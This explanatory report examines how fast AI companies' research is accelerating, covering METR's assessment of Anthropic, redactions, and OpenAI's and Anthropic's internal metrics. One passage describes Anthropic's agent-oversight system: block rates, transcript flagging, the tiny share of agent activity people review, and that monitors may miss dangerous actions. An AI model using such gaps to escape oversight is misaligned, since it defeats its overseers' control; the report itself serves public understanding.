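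Many developers now reward a model only when a program confirms its final answer. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), this removes the weakness for final answers, but step verifiers bring it back. The program has to recognize that 0.05 and 1/20 are the same answer, but it is much harder to fool than a learned judge and needs no human grading of steps. In *Thoughts on reasoning*, Lambert describes this kind of training and says he and his colleagues used very similar techniques for Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024.

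The main result of *Let's Verify Step by Step* was correct for choosing among solutions but did not carry over to training, so readers could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Lightman gave one hint of this in his July talk, when he said that a lot more data might close part of the gap between the verifier trained on graded answers and the one trained on graded steps. Developers can afford to collect that much data by grading answers automatically, but not by grading steps by hand.

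### Why the direction was easier to infer than the progress

Hiring Brown was strong evidence that OpenAI was pursuing general reasoning, because few companies would otherwise recruit a search specialist to work on it. But OpenAI had as much reason to hire him if its early results were poor as if they were excellent, so the hire was almost no evidence of its progress. The same applies to the papers, since a team may call something a natural next step whether or not it has already tried it.

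Few people would now remember the papers that led to o1 if OpenAI's work on reasoning had failed, as its work on robotics did. In 2019 the company trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and a reader who inferred that it was betting on robotics would have been right about its direction. Ilge Akkaya, who later worked on o1, joined the robotics team because robotics then seemed the way forward. But the work hit roadblocks, and OpenAI's breakthrough products turned out to be language models.

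Readers also could not tell from the published papers when a reasoning model would arrive. In mid-2023, they could reasonably have expected one in a year, in five years or never. New papers appeared in the months before the launch, including one on computation at answer time by Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. *o1* (2024), a page of notes on the model, dates that paper to August 2024. The new papers showed that other groups thought the idea was promising, but not that OpenAI had a product almost ready.

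### What was still hidden in 2025

Competitors learned from the o1 announcement that the approach worked, and they followed quickly. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that the approach spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in only a few months. DeepSeek published a comparable recipe for its R1 model in January 2025, which let outsiders study the method directly.

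OpenAI's curves showed that more reinforcement learning had helped so far, but not what would happen with 100 times as much. Developers might run out of problems with checkable answers, or find that further gains required a larger underlying model. Small experiments could not show how far the gains would continue, and the companies able to run large ones kept most of their results private.

Later in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training had probably used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. (This assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is likely but unconfirmed.) Epoch AI also estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while computation for pretraining grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining,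 those rates would make the two equal in roughly four to seven months. After that, reasoning training could no longer grow much faster than a company's whole computing budget. Some of the rapid progress after o1 therefore came from a one-time opportunity to scale up a new stage of training that had started small.

### How late the change became measurable

Epoch AI eventually found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in about April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. The April date comes from fitting a trend to released models, so it doesn't show when the method began working inside OpenAI.

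The data behind this finding run to December 2025, about 20 months after the acceleration began. A rough calculation shows why the acceleration took so long to detect. If the best score now rises by 14 points a year, a 90% acceleration implies that it previously rose by about 7.4 points a year. When OpenAI announced o1, five months after the change, the best score would have been only about 3 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's 90% credible interval for o1-preview, the version released that day, runs from 129.7 to 139.7, so a 3-point difference would have been within the uncertainty. By December 2025 the difference would have grown to about 11 points.

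Individual tests showed the improvement much sooner. On the AIME, a math competition, GPT-4o scored 12% and o1 scored 74%. But the AIME covers only one kind of problem, and o1-preview was no better than GPT-4o at some writing tasks. Outsiders had to wait for more models to learn whether AI as a whole was improving faster, and by then OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5.

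## Anthropic's public reports compared with what METR saw inside

When reasoning models changed the pace of AI in 2024, outsiders needed more than a year of new releases to measure the change. In 2026 a similar question arose about how much Anthropic was speeding up its progress by using its models to help build the next ones. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up a developer's progress in this way. At a factor of 2, a company makes in six months the progress that would take a year without AI.

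Anthropic commented on its own acceleration in several public documents during the year. It also showed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a private version of one of these documents and gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access to internal data and researchers. Comparing the public documents with what METR saw suggests that Anthropic's public statements were mostly accurate, but that readers relying on them would probably have underestimated the acceleration. METR's conclusions are harder to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

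### The February report and its staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences because its staff understood that field best. If Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it presumably could not automate other sciences either.

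Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

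Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on these employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also noted that Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, and that the form asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

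METR's more basic objection to the argument was that AI can greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If models did the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, a company would still need people to choose the direction of research, but it could progress far faster.

In its original review, released in May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR still agreed with the conclusion. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such work, and people had been using the model for months without any public report of it automating an important field. A reader who rejected Anthropic's claim because the argument was weak would have been wrong. Outsiders had no similar record of public use to check claims about Anthropic's next major model, Mythos Preview, because the company did not release it to the public.

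### What a fourfold gain in productivity means

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff estimated their productivity gain from the model at about four times, compared with an average of about 2.5 times for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. It still judged that the model did not pose the risks it associates with automated research, but with less confidence than ever, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of notes on the card. The model had reached the ceiling of all the task-based tests in this area, and in one case it made a piece of low-level code run 399 times faster. One of 18 employees surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

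It would be easy to read the survey as evidence that Anthropic was progressing four times as fast. The safety research group Redwood Research explained why that does not follow in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose that AI really helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff think, write and code at four times their normal speed. They would still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power, and they could not make the company's stock of chips grow any faster. With the amount of computing power for experiments held constant, Redwood's rough model is:

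P = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

L is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, and P is the factor by which overall progress speeds up. The exponent is 0.55 because labor is only one of the things needed to find better methods. Redwood assumes about two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs, which it treats as unaffected by how fast staff work. If L is 4, better methods arrive about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood thought exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 were also somewhat plausible. Those would give overall factors of about 1.3 and 2.1.

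Redwood also doubted that L was 4. Its best guess was about 1.55, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Employees may have estimated how long their current tasks would take without AI, which exaggerates the benefit if many of those are low-value tasks that people would never have done by hand. A survey that METR (2026) published in May raised similar doubts. Its respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overrate such gains.

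Anthropic and Redwood disagreed even more about how far Anthropic was from doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling would require a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood's formula requires only 5.3x, and Redwood understood that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8x. Anthropic may have meant only that answers to its loosely worded survey would have to average 40x before progress doubled. It published almost nothing about the survey's wording, so readers could not tell whether it was far from doubling its pace or fairly close.

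In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and was improving along the expected trend. In July, however, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were plausibly making individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument, summarized in METR's *Notes*, was based on a rise in code output published in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, though Anthropic itself thought the rise overstated the productivity gain. In Redwood's formula, doubling the speed of labor makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

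### Two versions of the August report

A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the rule in force since July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

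In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. It also said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), based on a reading of all 186 pages, judged that Anthropic held that rating with noticeably less conviction than before.

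METR read a private version of Anthropic's report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the research speedup in that version was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that research was going 1.97 times as fast by one leading indicator. It thought that describing the speedup as about 2 would have been more informative than calling it below 2.

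METR had a good point. Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, but it would have been just as true at 1.3 as at 1.97. A reader who thought every value between 1.2 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.6 and supposed that the company had some way to go. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

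In late September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Combined with the August statement, this would have given readers a range of 1.5 to 2, much closer to the private estimate, provided that both documents measured the same thing. In early November, less than three months after its public position had been "not yet", Anthropic told investors in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

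### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and reported its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

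Anthropic also gave METR scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Those dates let METR place models that were never released on the same timeline as released ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

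Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program so that it passes its tests, have clear instructions and gradable results. METR was uncertain how far the gains extended to less well-specified work, such as deciding which research idea deserves a month of work.

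Anthropic's August statement and METR's conclusion are based on slightly different comparisons. Anthropic compared its current research with what the same research would be like without AI. METR compared the current pace with the earlier one, so its factor of 2 includes the effects of anything else that had changed, such as the number of researchers. METR's conclusion is also about October, whereas Anthropic's August report covered the company only up to July 15.

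### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main public evidence for METR's judgment comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, adapted from Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so a model's AECI score is not comparable with its score on the public index.

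METR measured acceleration by dividing the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 by the rate before. Its main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, which would mean that the company now makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

| METR's analysis | Acceleration | New pace, if the old one was 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 15 to 28 |
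| Range across other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11 to 29 |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 | 14 |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its results ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

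Such assumptions matter because the best models now get most of the tasks right. Under the public index's formula, with a slope of 0.1, a model that improves from 50% to 55% on a benchmark gains 2 points of capability, while one that improves from 90% to 95% gains about 7.5. A few extra correct answers near the maximum score therefore raise the capability estimate a lot, and an analyst who makes a different assumption about the hardest tasks will get a different rate of progress. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum, so this problem is worst for the most capable models.

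The lower figure of 1.4 is a serious challenge to the main estimate. METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make 1.9 the better guide to Anthropic. METR's overall judgment of about 2 is at the upper end of what these numbers alone would support, and METR based it partly on evidence it could not publish.

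### What the unreleased models changed

Public data gave outsiders good reason to doubt that anything had changed. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the public index had risen in a straight line since September 2024. That line follows the best model from any company, so it could stay straight while one company sped up and overtook the others. Mowshowitz thought that even Anthropic's own released models could validly be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace.

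A move to a larger model could plausibly explain a single jump. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line, and a company can make such a move once and then return to its old pace. A lasting increase in pace matters more because the extra progress keeps growing. In the invented example below, the old pace is again 10 points a year, and the jump adds 5 points within the first six months.

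| Months since the change | Old pace | One jump, then the old pace | Double the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

At six months, nobody could distinguish the jump from the doubled pace, but at twelve months they differ by 5 points. An outsider who has only the six-month model must wait for the next release to find out which is right, while the company can already test a newer, unreleased model.

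METR had scores for Anthropic's recent internal models, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for one of its Haiku models gave an estimated acceleration of about 1.7, and that adding the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The increase was small, but the added models made it much harder to explain the acceleration as one unusually good release. People who had only the scores of released models could not have learned this in time, however careful their statistics.

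METR also cautioned that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make its later pace look more impressive. The problem is greater for the company's threshold, which compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose Anthropic averaged 10 points a year in METR's comparison period, had once sustained 13, and now manages 20. Its pace would be 2 times METR's baseline but only about 1.5 times the rate used for the threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment and saw only the redacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but the published index figures are not enough to show it.

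### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It guessed AI's share at about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If overall progress is twice as fast, that share implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

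In interviews, one researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but that with AI people now tested far more of their ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, so the 80% is METR's own judgment.

Staff estimated much larger gains in their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Redwood's formula, a twelvefold gain in the speed of labor would make overall progress almost three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

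Cotra thought the twelvefold figure might still be about right. Like Redwood, she reasoned that better methods must arrive more than twice as fast to double overall progress, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers do not speed up. She put the required factor at 2 to 3. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She then raised the estimate to about 10, because researchers were using up the easier ideas faster, which makes good ones harder to find. The result is close to the Slack polls, but both numbers are too imprecise for the match to be strong confirmation.

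The same reasoning bears on the dispute about Mythos Preview. Under Redwood's formula, labor would have to speed up about 4.2 times to make overall progress 1.8 times as fast, the amount METR's guess attributes to AI. In the spring, Redwood had thought a fourfold speedup very unlikely, but by October its own model implied roughly that much. Anthropic had better models by then, so this does not vindicate the earlier survey. It does count against Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain of about 40 times, because the pace had already roughly doubled when staff were reporting a gain of 12 times.

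METR reported that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", meaning early hints that such contributions could come soon.

### Which forecasts were too low

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Cotra wrote that the findings suggested faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic was several months ahead of that scenario.

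The forecasters were probably wrong. But METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast looks too low against METR's central estimate, but about right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and thought others should not have been. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up, and he had believed them. Many forecasters understandably discounted such statements, because self-reported productivity is unreliable and AI companies gain from looking advanced, but in this case they probably discounted them too much. They were right to dismiss the fourfold survey as a measure of progress, but a smaller acceleration could already have been under way.

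Forecasts of what comes next depend mainly on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which faster research produces better models that speed up research further, leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The extrapolation could fail if computing power for experiments runs short or good ideas become scarce quickly enough. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check it.

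### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are the kind of evidence METR had asked for in its review of the February report, which recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency as an early sign of acceleration.

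Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

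This explanation is plausible, because a rival that learned which part of Anthropic's research had gained most from AI, or what was holding up the rest, would know where to put its own effort. Secrecy here serves both Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in slowing a race between developers, but it also lets the company avoid scrutiny of its most important claims. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

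Anthropic had been less restrictive on other subjects. It redacted nothing from METR's review of the automated-research section of its February report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the danger from misbehaving AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, no participating company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. The heavy redactions came when METR examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and why. Outsiders trying to judge a developer's progress want this information most, and competitors could also use it.

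The redactions are weak evidence of whether Anthropic's progress was faster than the published account suggests. Anthropic would have wanted to hide estimates of its algorithmic progress whether its research was going 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, since a rival could learn from them in both cases. Mowshowitz read METR as implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make, and METR's conclusions do go somewhat beyond the published index figures, which supports his reading. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

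Readers can see that the index rose faster, but not most of the reasons for attributing the rise to AI. They therefore have to trust that METR weighed the hidden evidence sensibly, and that Anthropic's choice of what to share did not mislead METR.

There are reasons to give METR a good deal of trust. It kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. It had publicly criticized the February report. Its team's estimate was also higher than the team had expected, which suggests the staff weren't simply trying to confirm their views. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in the future if it criticized redactions. If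 that risk affected the assessment at all, it probably made METR's complaints milder.

Outsiders can check some of the related evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published two weeks after the assessment, presents METR's tests of public models and reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. These tests can't replace the redacted material, because they don't show how Anthropic uses its models or how fast its unreleased ones are improving. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to obtain the full assessment that way.

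## OpenAI's and Anthropic's published measurements of AI-assisted research

While METR was still working inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, OpenAI on September 6, 2026, and Anthropic on September 17. These posts are a new kind of publication because they report the pace of work inside a company but almost nothing about its methods. A rival can't use such figures to build a better model, which may be why companies that keep their methods secret are willing to release them.

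In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much the models speed up AI development.

The published figures cover research inputs, such as staff time, computing power and the running time of AI agents; the activity of people and agents, such as writing code or running experiments; and results, meaning better models and methods. Outsiders mainly want to know about results, but most of the figures describe inputs and activity.

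### OpenAI's September figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than people's total working time. OpenAI calculated the ratio by converting agents' total running time into standard eight-hour days. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, and the total includes agents working at the same time and subagents that other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents at once for two hours adds a full agent-workday, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. OpenAI had earlier reported that by June its heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

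OpenAI also valued this use at the prices outside developers pay, so its own costs are probably lower. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The gap suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of the total. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

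In August, the average number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This average leaves out people who ran no experiments. OpenAI noted that the number had risen along with the use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its computing power had also grown significantly over the same period.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI also found fewer posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Attendance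 fell at office hours that several teams had held to help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. These declines are some of the better evidence in the post, since researchers would have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers had been useless.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the published success rates are too high if agents do better on tasks that are easy to check.

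One passage revealed more than OpenAI stated. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra, one of its newest models, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI didn't give Astra's share of the total, but a reader can work it out:

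0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2 ≈ 2.9

Before the restrictions, the other models must have been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the total. The figures show that restricting one model barely reduced the amount of training, because researchers moved the computing power to other models.

### The "research intern"

In September, OpenAI claimed it had reached a goal it announced the previous fall, to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

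The claim is hard to test because the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have, and because OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether its system met it. The figure on human intervention covers tasks of up to eight hours, well short of a few days. The claim may still be true, because the definition allows for human direction, but the measurements are more informative than the word "intern".

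### What the November follow-up added

OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. Its most widely quoted figure, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), was that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The title refers to how much success varied with the type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with inference, the running of trained models. A single average therefore hides that agents can take over most of one job while people still do most of another.

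The ratio of agent time to human labor had meanwhile risen from 3.1 to 5.7, an increase of 84% in about three months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, quotes both ratios.

Some readers took the new data as a reason to expect slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared models' success on work inside OpenAI with forecasts based on METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on September 1. That was 133 times the estimate for real work inside OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. A similar comparison with data from a Google model card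 gave about 9 minutes.

Naam is right that benchmark results are a poor guide to how well agents do a company's everyday work. METR's tests have clear instructions and gradable answers, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on things the agent hasn't seen. But the gap between benchmark and everyday performance doesn't show that the benchmark results are wrong. Some of the requests may have been impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum, and a person given the same short message might also have failed. Unreliable agents can also speed up research a good deal if researchers can spot failures quickly and try again.

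### Anthropic's three measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power, and it gave Anthropic's own figures for each. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic also described its methods in detail so that other companies could use them.

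Anthropic measured the share of research done by AI using a scale from Epoch AI with six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

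The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. By this measure, AI led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

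The rise to 26% depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If much of the work was just below the line in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large share of it across. Anthropic also used its own model to grade how much that model had done. People could check a sample of the grades, and the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would be well placed to do so.

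A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised a deeper problem with such figures, which is that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lead 100 tasks a month, and agents make another 35 minor tasks worth doing and lead those themselves. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still lead as many as before.

The second measure concerns oversight. A monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low rate of blocked actions is not by itself evidence of safety, because it could mean either that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses it.

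These oversight figures also show the scale of Anthropic's internal AI use. If the flags cover one or two of every thousand transcripts, as Anthropic says, agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. They also quote Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August.

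For the third measure, Anthropic recorded how it split its computing power between AI development and safety research in the week of July 13 to 20. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the split doesn't show how much effort the company puts into safety. One week is also a small sample, since starting or stopping a large training run can change the split. Anthropic argued that computing power is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify, but they have had little chance to do so yet. During METR's assessment that autumn, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety.

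### Sorting the figures

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Agent running time, spending on agents | Division of computing power |
| Activity | Code written, experiments run, tasks completed, requests for help | Share of work that AI leads |
| Results | OpenAI ECI, in the November post | None of the three measures |

Anthropic's oversight figures don't fit any of these groups, because they concern control over research and not its pace.

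OpenAI used a similar division in November, but it listed lines of code and experiments as "outputs" alongside "OpenAI ECI", a measure named after the Epoch Capabilities Index. Code and experiments are outputs in the sense that researchers produce them, but neither is progress in itself, because ten bad experiments add more to the count than one good one.

Results are harder to measure promptly. In a July 2026 note, METR distinguished AI's contribution to research from the resulting capabilities, and pointed out that faster growth in capabilities can be seen only once a model has the new capabilities. Input figures are available immediately but may have little to do with progress. A company that wants to give early warning of faster progress therefore has to publish some figures of both kinds and show over time how closely they are related.

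### Why more code need not mean faster progress

OpenAI gave good reasons, in both its data and its caveats, not to treat these figures as a measure of progress. A new idea improves a model only after someone has designed it, built the software to test it, evaluated the results, caught the bugs and added it to a main training run. If any step goes wrong, the idea doesn't improve the model. As agents take over some of this work, the tasks they can't do make up more of what remains, and OpenAI expects the overall pace to rise more slowly than its metrics.

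The standard way to calculate this effect is Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing an average of eight times as much code as before. If writing code took up half the time of a project and became eight times as fast, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be at most twice as fast.

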